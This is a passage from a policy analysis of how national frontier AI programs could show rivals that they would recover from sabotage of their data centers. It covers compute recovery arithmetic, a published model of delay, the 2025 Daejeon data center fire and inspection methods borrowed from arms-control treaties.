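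The check would confirm the calculations but not where they were done. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also generate artificial tapes to simulate failures, and a run that follows one of these produces the same sort of record as a run that lost real chips. All the learners could have been in one building. To rule that out, the checker would have to combine the tape with the response-time tests described for stored copies, carried out at each site during the run.

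### The four tests applied to training

A rival can check the methods for training across many sites almost completely, but it can check hardly anything about a state's own frontier runs. It can see that a country has many large sites, and it can buy or copy the software, but only the companies know whether engineers have used that software on the country's largest models.

A small demonstration would not prove that a program is resilient, because fragile programs could stage one too. Training Covenant-72B needed as few as 160 chips at a time, so all 50 fragile programs in the earlier example could do the same. The rival's expected gain from attacking would stay at 13.5 months, so it would attack.

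A demonstration with a frontier-size model would be much harder. Only the 20 fragile programs that look dispersed have enough sites to attempt it, and perhaps five of them, or 10% of all fragile programs, could succeed by diverting chips and staff for a month. The expected delay from attacking a program that succeeded would be about 5 months. This would deter even a rival that had thought only one program in five was resilient, because the demonstration deters any rival whose earlier estimate was above about 19%.

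That result depends on all the resilient programs being able to give the same demonstration. A program with a large backup campus may be fully resilient without having learned distributed training, because it can restart from a checkpoint. If only half the resilient programs could give the demonstration, the sceptical rival's limit would fall to about 9% and it would attack.

Publishing a method does little to weaken the program that publishes it, but it gives rivals the same protection. A state that wants to keep the option of sabotaging others may regard that as a loss. Regulators also worry that the same methods could make large training runs harder to find. Detailed logs are more sensitive than the method, because they could reveal the size of a secret model, how quickly it is improving and how a company divides work among its sites. For most purposes, a rival needs to know only how much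 computing capacity the run lost and how much it slowed down. Whether witnesses could confirm this without learning more depends on how inspections are designed.

A successful demonstration in which sites simply switch off would also not show whether the run could withstand bad updates. Averaging protects a run from a site that goes silent, but a site that sends bad updates can damage the model everywhere. Covenant-72B needed defenses against this because strangers could take part. A validator tested whether each site's update improved the model on a small sample of data, and the system limited the influence of unusually large updates. A company that trusts all its own sites may have no such checks.

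It also would not show how long the program could tolerate having less computing power. Continuing a run at half speed protects the model in training, but the company still needs chips for its next model and its customers, and it must eventually replace what it lost.

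## How quickly could a damaged program rebuild, and what would show it?

A preventive attacker wants to delay a program, so what it gains by destroying data centers depends on how long the program takes to replace them. A frontier AI program can replace equipment unusually quickly because it is growing so fast. If its compute triples every year, two thirds of the capacity it will have in twelve months has yet to arrive, so an attack on its data centers today could not destroy that capacity.

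### How growth repairs losses

Suppose installed compute triples each year, an attack destroys 90% of it, and new chips keep arriving on the schedule set before the attack. Call the level before the attack 1. The program has 0.1 left and needs another 0.9, which the old schedule would deliver in about seven months. If only half the planned chips arrive, it needs about 11 months. The general formula is

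months to regain the old level = 12 × log(1 + *L* / *D*) / log(*G*)

where *L* is the share of compute lost, *D* is the share of planned deliveries that still arrive, and *G* is the yearly growth factor, here 3.

| Planned deliveries that still arrive | Months to recover after losing 50% | Months to recover after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 7 |
| Half | 8 | 11 |
| A quarter | 12 | 17 |
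| A tenth | 20 | 25 |

Rebuilding time depends more on future chip supply than on the size of the initial loss. If all planned chips arrive, a program that loses 90% of its compute takes less than three months longer to rebuild than one that loses 50%. If only a quarter arrive, the program that loses 90% takes ten months longer than it would with full deliveries.

A program could regain its original compute and still be behind its plan. If deliveries stayed on schedule, a year after the 90% loss it would have 2.1 times its original compute instead of the planned 3 times, which puts it about four months behind. If deliveries were halved, it would have 1.1 times and be 11 months behind.

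An attacker might care more about how much computing the program can do in total, since training and experiments use up chip time. By that measure, the work planned for the next 12 months would take 16 months with full deliveries and 20 months with half. In the example where a rival gains 1 from each month of delay and loses 12 from an open attack, it would gain 4 or 8 from these delays, so attacking would leave it worse off in both cases.

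These results depend on the growth rate. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the program would need 19 months to recover from the 90% loss, even with every delivery on time. A country cut off from foreign chips, or one whose investors had lost enthusiasm, would recover much more slowly than one in a boom.

The formula also leaves out repairs to the damaged buildings, because the new chips go into buildings that were already under construction for them. Recovery depends on those unfinished sites, the power lines that will feed them and the suppliers that equip them. If an attack delays any of these, fewer chips go into service on time, and the program moves to a lower row of the table.

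### A model of losses and delay

Felix Choussat published a more detailed calculation on the online forum LessWrong in 2026. He developed the work as a research fellow mentored by Oscar Delaney, a critic of MAIM. Choussat presents the results as his own, though he now works at the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the MAIM proposal.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the number and speed of chips with improvements in algorithms. If a new method halves the computing needed to train an AI model, the same chips count for twice as much. Choussat set a level of effective compute that would be enough for superintelligence, then estimated how much later a country would reach it after losing part of its compute. He took global growth from a published forecast and each country's share from public data. He put China's share of the world's AI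 compute at about 14% today and assumed that tighter controls on chip imports and smuggling would reduce it to 9% by the time of an attack.

The model has three scenarios:

- In the minimal one, a country loses either much of its data center capacity or its supply of new advanced chips.
- In the medium one, it loses both at once.
- In the maximal one, it also keeps losing 90% of the new compute it installs each month.

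Losing between 50% and 90% of existing compute had very little effect on the timeline, because new chips soon replaced the old ones. Losing chip production had a peak effect nearly ten times as large. That effect shrank as a country approached superintelligence, since by then it would already have installed most of the chips it needed. The medium scenario did not raise the peak much, but the delay stayed large for longer. Continuing losses caused the longest delays.

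Overall, Choussat estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

The simple formula gives results of the same order. If a program loses 90% of its compute and 90% of every later delivery, it always has a tenth of what it planned. If planned compute triples every year, the program stays about 25 months behind for as long as the losses continue. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both calculations assume rapid growth, so it isn't evidence that the growth would continue.

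### Years are not nothing

Choussat concludes that attacks on compute could delay a determined state but not stop it. Delay alone could still make an attack worthwhile. In the example, a delay of one to five years is worth between 12 and 60 to the attacker, and an open attack has a cost of 12, so even a one-year delay would break even.

But the cost of 12 is much too low for the attacks that produce these delays. Choussat estimates that an attacker would have to disable several dozen sites, by a conservative count, in a country with nuclear weapons. Losing the supply of advanced chips would also hurt the attacker if it bought from the same factories. He thinks this is a particular problem for China, which depends heavily on imported Nvidia chips. An attack that delayed the program by years would therefore mean a major war, and the fear of that war would deter the attacker more than the defender's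 ability to rebuild would.

He also doubts that the time gained would be worth much. A country that survived such an attack would probably move its leading project into protected sites under military control, trust the attacker less and put less effort into making its systems safe. But a government that believed its survival was at stake might accept a worse relationship in return for two more years to catch up.

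The result for existing data centers alone best supports a claim of resilience. An attacker hoping to avoid a wider war would want to attack only a few of them, and according to both the model and the simple formula, it would gain only months. The defender could then argue that a small attack would achieve little and a large one would be ruinous. That argument holds only if chips keep arriving and somebody keeps paying for them.

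### Who would pay?

Choussat acknowledges in a footnote that an attack would probably frighten investors and insurers away from new data centers. For his results, he assumes that the government keeps the original schedule anyway, whatever it costs.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, or about 2% of the country's GDP. Rebuilding all 96 AI data centers that analysts have mapped worldwide, with their 15.1 gigawatts of capacity, would cost less than that, about $574 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt.

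Nearly all of that spending depends on private expectations of profit. If investors withdrew half of it after an attack, the government would have to provide about $335 billion a year, or 1% of GDP, to stay on schedule. A rich country can spend that much in an emergency, and the United States spends about three times as much on defense. But legislators would need time to approve the money, and officials would need time to decide which companies received it. If deliveries stopped for six months and then resumed at the planned rate, recovery would take 10 to 11 months instead of seven.

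Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so data center owners would bear the loss unless the government compensated them. A government could promise compensation in law in advance. Britain set up a public war damage scheme in 1941, during the German bombing, and rivals could easily read a similar law for data centers. It would still be a promise to act later, but breaking it would expose the government to lawsuits from powerful companies.

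Political will is harder to predict than money. A country that had just suffered a large attack might pour resources into AI, as Choussat assumes, or decide that its armed forces, power grid and hospitals needed the money and the engineers more. It might also agree to limits on AI to end the conflict. Its leaders probably do not know which they would choose, so no display can prove what they would do.

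Choussat's estimates also cover only losses of compute and chip supply, leaving out the attacks on energy infrastructure that IAPS includes when it restates the argument for MAIM. He takes software progress from an existing forecast in which more compute leads to better algorithms. If good ideas depend mostly on a few hundred experienced researchers, losing compute would matter less than he estimates and losing staff would matter more.

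### Pooling what survives

A damaged country could recover some of its research capacity without new chips by moving surviving ones from other uses to research. In Choussat's model, the government gives the leading AI company nine tenths of the country's remaining compute and of all later deliveries, and the company stops serving customers and uses everything for research. Pooling compute this way in the same month as the attack almost cancelled the delay in the medium scenario. If a country lost only its chip supply, its leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

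An example shows why pooling has such a large effect. Suppose the leading company has 25% of a country's compute and, as Choussat assumes at the start, uses 37% of its capacity for customers. That leaves it about 16% of the country's compute for research. If an attack destroys 90% of the country's compute evenly, the company's research share falls to 1.6% of the original total. Pooling raises it to 9%. After a year of full deliveries, the pooled company would have four times as much compute for research as it had planned.

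However, the government could have pooled the country's compute without being attacked. If it had, the company would have even more compute a year later, and the attack would still set it back about four months, as in the simple calculation. The delay is "cancelled" only if an attacked country that pools is compared with an unattacked one that does not. Choussat himself expects the fears that would lead to an attack to push governments toward nationalizing compute, so a rival should not assume that its target would have left the chips where they were without an attack.

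*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that China will centralize its compute early, in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. That would use up most of the reserve China could otherwise pool after an attack. A country where many companies hold compute for ordinary business has more to redirect after an attack than one that has already committed all its compute to its leading laboratory.

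Pooling would also take more than a month in most countries. The surviving chips would be of different types, spread across many buildings and running other companies' software. Engineers could use them immediately for small experiments, but one large training run would need the methods for training across sites, with some loss of quality. Hospitals, banks and government departments would lose services they rely on, and some customers would sue.

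Concentrated ownership would help in the United States, where five companies own most of the compute. The government has also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders ahead of commercial ones, including for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rivals can see this history, but no government has taken over commercial compute on anything like the scale in the model.

### What takes longest to replace

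Money shortens some delays and hardly affects others. The rough times below are typical of recent years, and they vary by country and supplier.

| Item | Usual time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips from a working factory | Up to about half a year to make, package and test, plus any wait in the order queue | Moving ahead of other customers |
| A data center | A year or more | Using an existing building |
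| A large power transformer | Two to three years from order | Spares, or units intended for other projects |
| A new factory for advanced chips | Two to three years in Taiwan, about four for the first TSMC plant in Arizona | Very little once the original factories are gone |

In 2024 xAI, by its own account, installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in about four months. It could do this because the building already existed and Nvidia had the chips to sell. The example is good evidence of what a company in a hurry can do, but weak evidence of what it could do if chips were unavailable.

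The Carnegie Endowment published the paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues and summarizes its main finding as "time to power is what matters most". In the paper's financial model of data centers, a one-year delay costs an owner more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Permits and waiting lists for grid connections cause much of the delay.

A government at war could waive permits and move data centers to the front of the grid queue within days, but it would still have to wait for transformers to be built. Peacetime building times may therefore overestimate how long a determined government would need to rebuild after losing only buildings, and underestimate it after losing equipment that few factories make.

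Storing spare chips is an expensive way to speed up recovery. Suppose a program with 10 gigawatts of compute keeps another gigawatt's worth in a safe place, which would cost about $26 billion plus the cost of a site to run it. If an attack then destroyed 90% of the main fleet and none of the reserve, recovery with full deliveries would take 6.4 months instead of 7. The reserve would also become obsolete within a few years, so the program would have to keep replacing it. Spare electrical transformers are a better purchase because they cost little compared with chips, stay useful for decades and could remove one of the longest waits.

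More data centers cannot solve a shortage of new chips. A country could diversify by making chips at home, buying from factories in several allied countries, or ordering further ahead. Each takes years, and a domestic factory still needs machines, chemicals and memory chips from abroad. During the war with Iran, Epoch AI examined how a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz might affect AI. The risks it identified were energy shocks that would make chip factories and data centers harder to power, shortages of the helium that chip factories use, and direct attacks on Gulf states. A war can therefore disrupt a program's deliveries even if nobody attacks the program.

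China's weaknesses are different. Its own factories make less efficient chips, but they are less exposed to sanctions and foreign wars than imports are. Smugglers, who may have supplied about a third of its compute, are an unreliable source in an emergency. A claim by China that it could rebuild quickly would therefore depend on how many advanced chips its own factories can make, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

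### The fire at Daejeon

Disasters have tested how computing services recover, but not how frontier training does. On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which ran many of the South Korean government's computer systems. Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025) traces the fire to overheating lithium-ion batteries that contractors were moving to the basement as a precaution.

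The fire destroyed 96 systems, but all 647 at the site stopped. The government published frequent counts of its progress. Reports of these counts include Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* and w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Days after the fire | Systems restored | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | 3 | 47 of 647 | 7% | Asia Business Daily |
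| October 2 | 6 | 110 of 647 | 17% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 8 | 12 | 167 of 647 | 26% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 17 | 21 | 357 of 709 | 50% | Asia Business Daily |
| October 23 | 27 | up to 450 of 709 | 63% | w.media |

The count of affected systems rose from 647 to 709 during the recovery, so even the people running the site needed time to work out what they had lost. On September 29, officials expected full restoration to take at least two weeks. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that they allowed up to a month for the 96 destroyed systems. After three weeks, only half of the systems were working.

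Most of the delay came from systems that the fire had spared. It left 551 of the 647 systems intact, yet by October 8 engineers had restored at most 30% of those 551. A rival that judged the damage from the number of burned servers would have greatly underestimated the interruption. AI companies may face the same problem if an attack cuts power and cooling to a whole campus but destroys only one hall.

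Officials' earlier claim that more than 60% of the systems were backed up daily also proved misleading. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, which cites figures from a ruling-party lawmaker's office, only 28 of the 647 systems had a disaster recovery server ready to take over, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did.

The largest loss was a shared drive where civil servants kept their work. It held 858 terabytes, and Asia Business Daily quotes an official saying that nobody had backed it up because it was large, slow storage. Backing up 858 terabytes would have been cheap for a national government. A rival can usually assume that a sensible organization has taken cheap precautions, but that assumption is sometimes wrong.

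Engineers restored the most important systems first. After three weeks, 78% of the top-grade systems were back, compared with about 41% of the lowest-grade ones. An AI program would face a similar choice between restoring work on its newest model and restoring service to its customers.

Frontier training involves fewer separate systems than these government services, so engineers would have less software to untangle. But the services can run on ordinary servers, which a country can buy or rent quickly, while a large training run needs thousands of scarce chips with fast connections between them. The Korean fire is therefore good evidence that procedures and hidden dependencies slow recovery, but it is little help in estimating how long it takes to replace an AI cluster.

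Ukraine's experience in 2022 has the same limit. Shortly before Russia invaded, Ukraine's parliament allowed the government to keep state data in foreign clouds, and officials then copied important records abroad. This could keep services running because foreign companies had plenty of suitable servers. A country that had lost its frontier clusters could send its model files to an ally just as easily, but the ally would need thousands of spare AI chips to use them for training.

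### Evidence and promises

Rivals can already use satellite images to measure how fast a country builds data centers, and a record of dozens of sites is very hard to fake. But that record doesn't show how quickly a damaged program could rebuild, because the builders had suppliers, investors and electricity, and a fragile program with the same advantages would build just as quickly.

In the example of 50 resilient and 50 fragile programs, suppose 45 of the fragile ones have a record of fast construction because their customers also pay for speed. Attacking a program with such a record would cause an expected delay of 12.9 months, slightly more than the 12 at which an attack is worthwhile. A record of fast construction alone would therefore not deter a rival that thinks the program is equally likely to be resilient or fragile.

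Evidence about supply is more useful because it covers the part of recovery that peacetime growth hides. A rival can estimate a country's domestic chip output from factory construction, imports of manufacturing equipment, company accounts and the chips found inside products. Large orders from several foreign suppliers also leave traces in the buyer's and sellers' accounts. A government could exaggerate its output, but it would be harder to fake the chips running in its data centers year after year.

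China may prefer not to provide this evidence. CSIS expects it to hide both its strengths and its weaknesses to keep the United States uncertain. That uncertainty may make an attacker hesitate, but if China hides a strong domestic chip industry, its leaders cannot be confident that rivals understand how little an attack would achieve.

Outsiders can see only some of a program's spare equipment. Large power transformers are hard to hide, and utilities often have to report what they own. Chips in a warehouse are easy to hide, and a program could just as easily claim chips it does not have, so an announced reserve is unverified until somebody counts the chips and tests a sample. Even that would not show whether the program had the buildings, power and engineers to use them.

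Emergency laws for funding, compensation and pooling are public, so a rival can check whether the government has the powers it needs and whether it has used similar ones before, but not whether leaders would use them under attack. A government could make its promise to use them more believable by signing contracts in advance with the companies whose chips it would take, setting prices and listing the services that would stop. Those companies would then have a financial reason to prepare, and their preparations would leave records.

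The most informative evidence may come from events that nobody arranged for a foreign audience. Fires, storms and grid failures force companies to recover in front of customers, who notice when services return. South Korea's daily counts showed the world how unprepared its government had been. If an AI company returned to full service soon after losing a building, its rivals would have evidence of resilience that a fragile company could not produce on demand, although they would need to know how much computing it had lost.

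Companies also move equipment for commercial reasons, such as when a lease ends or a newer building opens. Engineers may shift thousands of chips to another site, and the time this takes is a small but real measure of how quickly they can put a cluster back to work. It leaves out the hardest part of rebuilding, which is getting new chips when every other buyer wants them too. No peacetime exercise can test that without destroying chips, so any claim that a state could replace a large share of a national program's chips will rest partly on estimates of factories and suppliers that the state may not control.

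## Could rivals be shown the evidence without learning what to steal or where to strike?

Satellite images, company accounts and published methods don't show a rival what matters most to it, whether work would really continue at another site. To find out, somebody the rival trusts would have to enter the data centers, or the owners would have to release records they normally keep secret. Either could help a thief or a saboteur. Governments have faced the same problem with weapons, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit them.

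### Enough to convince, too little to exploit

In their model, one state might arm in secret, and another has to decide whether to make a deal with it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

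In Iraq in the 1990s, the least evidence that would have reassured the United States was more than Saddam Hussein could safely reveal. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and proof of this might have prevented the 2003 war. But the office that had hidden those programs also guarded Saddam, while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with the plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at sites that mattered to Saddam's safety, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

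Britain between the world wars had a different reason to refuse inspections. Some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would also have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it was worth little.

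An AI program might turn inspectors away to hide its fragility, but a resilient program might also do so to protect secrets kept in the same building. A rival that treats every refusal as evidence of fragility could repeat the mistake the United States made over Iraq, when it took obstruction of inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can design inspections that reveal enough to verify compliance without revealing too much. The United States first proposed inspecting missile facilities anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations,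 but both governments judged the arrangement good enough.

Showing resilience should require less access than verifying disarmament, because a rival does not have to see the whole program. But while inspectors at a missile plant learn about the host's weaknesses by accident, a demonstration of resilience is about how the host copes with damage, so it is hard to keep out information a rival could use.

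The earlier example illustrates the risk. Suppose a visit raises the rival's confidence that a program is resilient from 50% to 90%. The expected delay from an open attack falls from 13.5 months to 5.1, far below the 12 at which attacking becomes worthwhile. But if the visitors also learn enough to raise the delay that an attack would cause a resilient program from 3 months to 10, the expected delay is 11.4 months, just low enough that the rival still holds back.

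Covert sabotage leaves a much smaller margin because the rival loses the equivalent of only one month by trying it. An operation that would gain the rival half a month is not worth trying, but it becomes worthwhile if what visitors learn raises the gain to two months. A host should therefore worry less about visitors counting its sites than about visitors learning how it protects the software that moves work between them.

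### Why AI is awkward to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation between states. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues applies that analysis to AI and places it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors could not check a limit on military AI without seeing the systems and code. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who saw the code would learn about much else. By contrast, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's conventional forces.

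Only part of this argument applies to resilience. A rival needs to know whether a backup site works, not whether it serves military or civilian users. But the site may hold customers' data, secret models and unpublished research methods, which a careless inspection could expose.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, gives four reasons why the United States and China would struggle to follow each other's progress closely enough for MAIM to work:

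- Chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it.
- Development takes place in many laboratories and sites, which makes it hard to watch.
- Agents who monitor a rival's progress can also steal the secrets behind it, so the monitoring may itself raise tensions.

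Arnold is writing about progress, but the first and last points also apply to resilience. Counting data centers reveals little about whether they can replace one another, and engineers invited to watch a recovery might learn methods for running enormous clusters. Arnold also expects states to release false information that understates their progress, to avoid sabotage. The same motive would lead them to overstate their resilience.

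*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. It also argues that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept verification they would otherwise refuse, such as checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. The first point is fair, but it does not improve visibility. The second may be right about verification in general, but Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so their inspections would confirm that sabotage could still work. A state displaying its resilience wants inspectors to conclude that sabotage would fail, and rivals that rely on the threat have little reason to help.

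### Guided visits

The simplest way to show the evidence is to let foreign experts visit. Experienced engineers could tell a working cluster from rows of empty cabinets, and could judge whether a site had enough power and cooling for the chips it claimed. But, like Hecker at Yongbyon, they would have to rely on what their hosts told them about anything they could not see running.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, made visits more informative by tying them to earlier declarations. Each side had to exhibit every type of long-range missile so that the other could confirm the dimensions in the treaty documents, according to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. Inspectors measured an exposed missile only from the outside, at points that the host's escort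 designated, according to another part of the FAS analysis. They could confirm the declared type without learning how the missile worked.

An AI company could likewise declare that a backup hall held 20,000 chips of a certain type and could be running a training job within a day. Visitors could count the racks, open a random sample and read the power meter while the chips ran a test program, without needing to see the company's models or software. This would address the suspicion that the hall was empty, but leave open whether it could take over a real job.

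Under START, a government could reject a proposed inspector only for a serious reason, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion. It could reject a proposed monitor for any reason, because monitors, who watched missile factories continuously, stayed longer and moved about more freely. An AI program could likewise accept a one-day visit more easily than a resident observer.

The risk of openness also differs between countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites, because inspectors would have less left to discover. By that reasoning, the United States could show more than China at the same risk, although American companies would still worry about their commercial secrets.

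### Lists that the rival can sample

A declared list of sites would cover much more of the program than a visit would. START required each side to state how many weapons of each type it had at each facility and to keep the figures current. FAS reports that each side could then make up to 15 short-notice inspections a year to check the figures and look for covert missile assembly. Inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country. New START, the 2010 successor treaty, allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Defence IQ.

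Random checks are good at exposing large lies. Suppose a state lists 100 sites that it says could take over frontier training, and 20 of them could not. Inspectors who checked 15 at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only two entries were false, the chance would be 28%, but missing them would matter less because a program with plenty of real backups could survive two false entries.

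However, a public list of backups would help an attacker. The state could instead publish the list with each entry sealed by a cryptographic commitment, the tool described earlier for model files. Inspectors would choose entries by number, and the state would open only those. After 15 checks, 85 entries would still be secret, and the state could not have altered any entry after seeing the inspectors' choices. The rival would still need to confirm that the entries described separate sites. No arms treaty discussed here used such a scheme.

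START also let each side inspect the other after exercises in which mobile missile launchers left their bases. The inspecting side could pick up to 40% of the participating bases at random and check that the launchers had returned or that the host could account for them. Because inspectors came after the exercise, they did not need to follow the dispersed launchers. These checks were meant to confirm the treaty's limits, but they show that two rivals accepted inspections around a dispersal exercise.

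### Bringing your own instruments

A rival is more likely to believe a measurement it makes itself. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to check the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the power of underground nuclear tests. They settled on two explosions in 1988. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, one was in Nevada and the other at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and both sides measured the yield of each.

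The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and that its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitoring equipment. At Semipalatinsk, the Soviets let the Americans bring their own rig and drill a hole to their specifications. A White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) said the tests had shown that CORRTEX, the American measuring method, was effective and unintrusive. The White House was promoting its own method, but the comparison helped end the dispute, and the treaty came into force in 1990, according to the center's *Lab-to-Lab*.

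AI rivals have no agreed way to measure a loss of computing capacity or a recovery from one. They could develop one at ordinary commercial data centers in both countries before either side showed anything important. Each side would bring its own meters, and the two would compare readings during a planned shutdown.

Equipment from a rival could also carry hidden devices. START had detailed procedures for examining the other side's equipment, and a host could insist on meters that measure only electric power and stay off the computer network. Power readings would show that one site had gone dark and another had become busy, but not what the second site was doing.

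### Switching off a site in front of witnesses

Large internet companies already run the kind of exercise a rival would want to see. In 2014 Facebook, now Meta, followed a series of smaller drills by shutting down a whole data center for a day to find out how its systems would respond. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) quotes the company's head of engineering as saying this meant turning off "tens of megawatts" of power. The company did not say which data center it had shut down.

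Dropbox, a file storage company, cut its San Jose data center off from the rest of its network in November 2021. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022), in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, report that the service did not go down. Their team had spent more than a year preparing, on top of about six years of wider work across the company.

Such a drill can show little about sudden loss. @Scale (2023), an engineering conference, describes Meta's "Power Storm" drills, in which engineers move traffic and important data out of a region before shutting its machines down in an orderly way. An attacker would not give them time to do this. In June, Meta (2026) announced a separate drill for power loss without notice, explaining that its established strategies worked well when it had at least a few hours' warning. Despite its long experience with planned shutdowns,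 Meta evidently thought it still had to test sudden ones.

These drills also involve services that normally run at several sites at once, so the other sites can answer users' requests when one stops. A large training run may occupy a single set of chips, so a company could pass a drill on its public services and still have nowhere to continue the run.

A fragile program could pass a drill that it controlled. It could choose an unimportant site, or quietly finish a site's important work the week before. It could also postpone research to keep chips idle elsewhere, then put them back to use after the witnesses left.

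Witnesses could block most of these tricks by choosing the site and the moment themselves. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the rival attacks if it expects a delay of more than 12 months. The shares of fragile programs that could pass are guesses, and every resilient program passes.

| Who chooses the site | Warning | Fragile programs that could pass | Expected delay if the rival began at 50% confidence | Expected delay if it began at 20% |
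|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | One month | 80% | 12.3 months | 19.0 months |
| The rival | One month | 40% | 9.0 months | 15.9 months |
| The rival | None | 10% | 4.9 months | 9.0 months |

Only the drill without warning deters the sceptical rival. It would still work if a fifth of the resilient programs failed, because the rival would expect an attack on a program that passed to delay it by 10 months. But a resilient program that failed would look fragile. Even a rival that initially thought the program equally likely to be resilient or fragile would expect an attack after a failed drill to cause a delay of about 20 months, and would attack. A government that was only 80% sure of passing would be taking a large risk, so it would probably rehearse in private first and invite witnesses only when it expected to succeed.

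Shutting down a site for a drill is affordable. Computing equipment costs about $26 billion per gigawatt by the earlier estimates, so if it loses its value over four years, each idle day wastes about $18 million per gigawatt. Losing customers or a training run would cost more, so the company would want to limit the drill to a few hours. A rival would learn more from a shutdown of several days, because a program can cover a short gap by delaying other work.

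The witnesses could use power meters and satellite images to confirm that the chosen site had stopped, then record how much computing capacity the program lost and when it recovered. The order in which systems came back would be more sensitive because it could reveal which ones everything else depended on. The host should keep that order secret.

Even an honest drill is less severe than an attack, because the equipment is undamaged, the staff are safe and the site comes back online afterwards. A country could switch off several sites at once, at a much higher cost, but it could not rehearse losing its engineers in the same way.

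### Would a rival believe an auditor?

An auditor could watch drills and read confidential records, then publish only a conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that leading technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

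None of this is a mandate to test resilience. An evaluator who checks whether a model is dangerous has no particular reason to ask whether another site could continue training it. Audits of internal controls come closer, because at cloud companies they often cover backup and recovery. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a recovery plan and follows it without seeing the company lose a major site.

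A rival government would also have reason to doubt an auditor paid by the company and subject to American law. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party can resolve the conflict between transparency and security only if both sides trust it to be able and willing to do the job. The inspected state has to trust it to keep secrets, and the rival has to trust it to report unfavorable findings. An auditor from the inspected country can more easily win the inspected state's trust than the rival's.

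Like other company statements, an attestation would be better evidence if the auditor wrote it for customers rather than for foreign governments. It would be stronger still if the auditor published what test it watched, how much notice it gave and what share of capacity was lost, because a fragile program could also obtain a statement that "the company maintains appropriate recovery procedures."

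A team from a neutral country, or one with members from both sides, would be easier for the rival to believe. But it would also be an attractive target for spies. The United States, for example, reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. The team could reduce this danger by examining records only on the company's premises and taking away only the answers to a few agreed questions.

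### Testing with a model that nobody needs to steal

A state could demonstrate resilience with an older or smaller model instead of its newest one. A thief would gain little from an old model, but a small test is weak evidence of resilience at full scale, as the public training runs over the internet showed. A better choice would be a run as large as a real one that trains a worthless model from a published design and public data. Witnesses could interrupt the run and watch it continue elsewhere.

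The run would occupy the same chips, power and network links as a real one. On the earlier assumption, using a gigawatt of computing equipment for a week would cost about $125 million in lost value. That is much more than the Nevada test cost, but small for a program that spends tens of billions of dollars a year.

The witnesses would still see how well the company's systems handled a very large run, which might interest a competitor. The company could limit this by reporting the slowdown as a percentage and withholding the speed. The rival would not know whether the secret run used the same recovery software, because companies often customize the software for their most ambitious runs, and a team under pressure might leave out features that slow training down.

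## When does a claim of resilience make rivals more suspicious?

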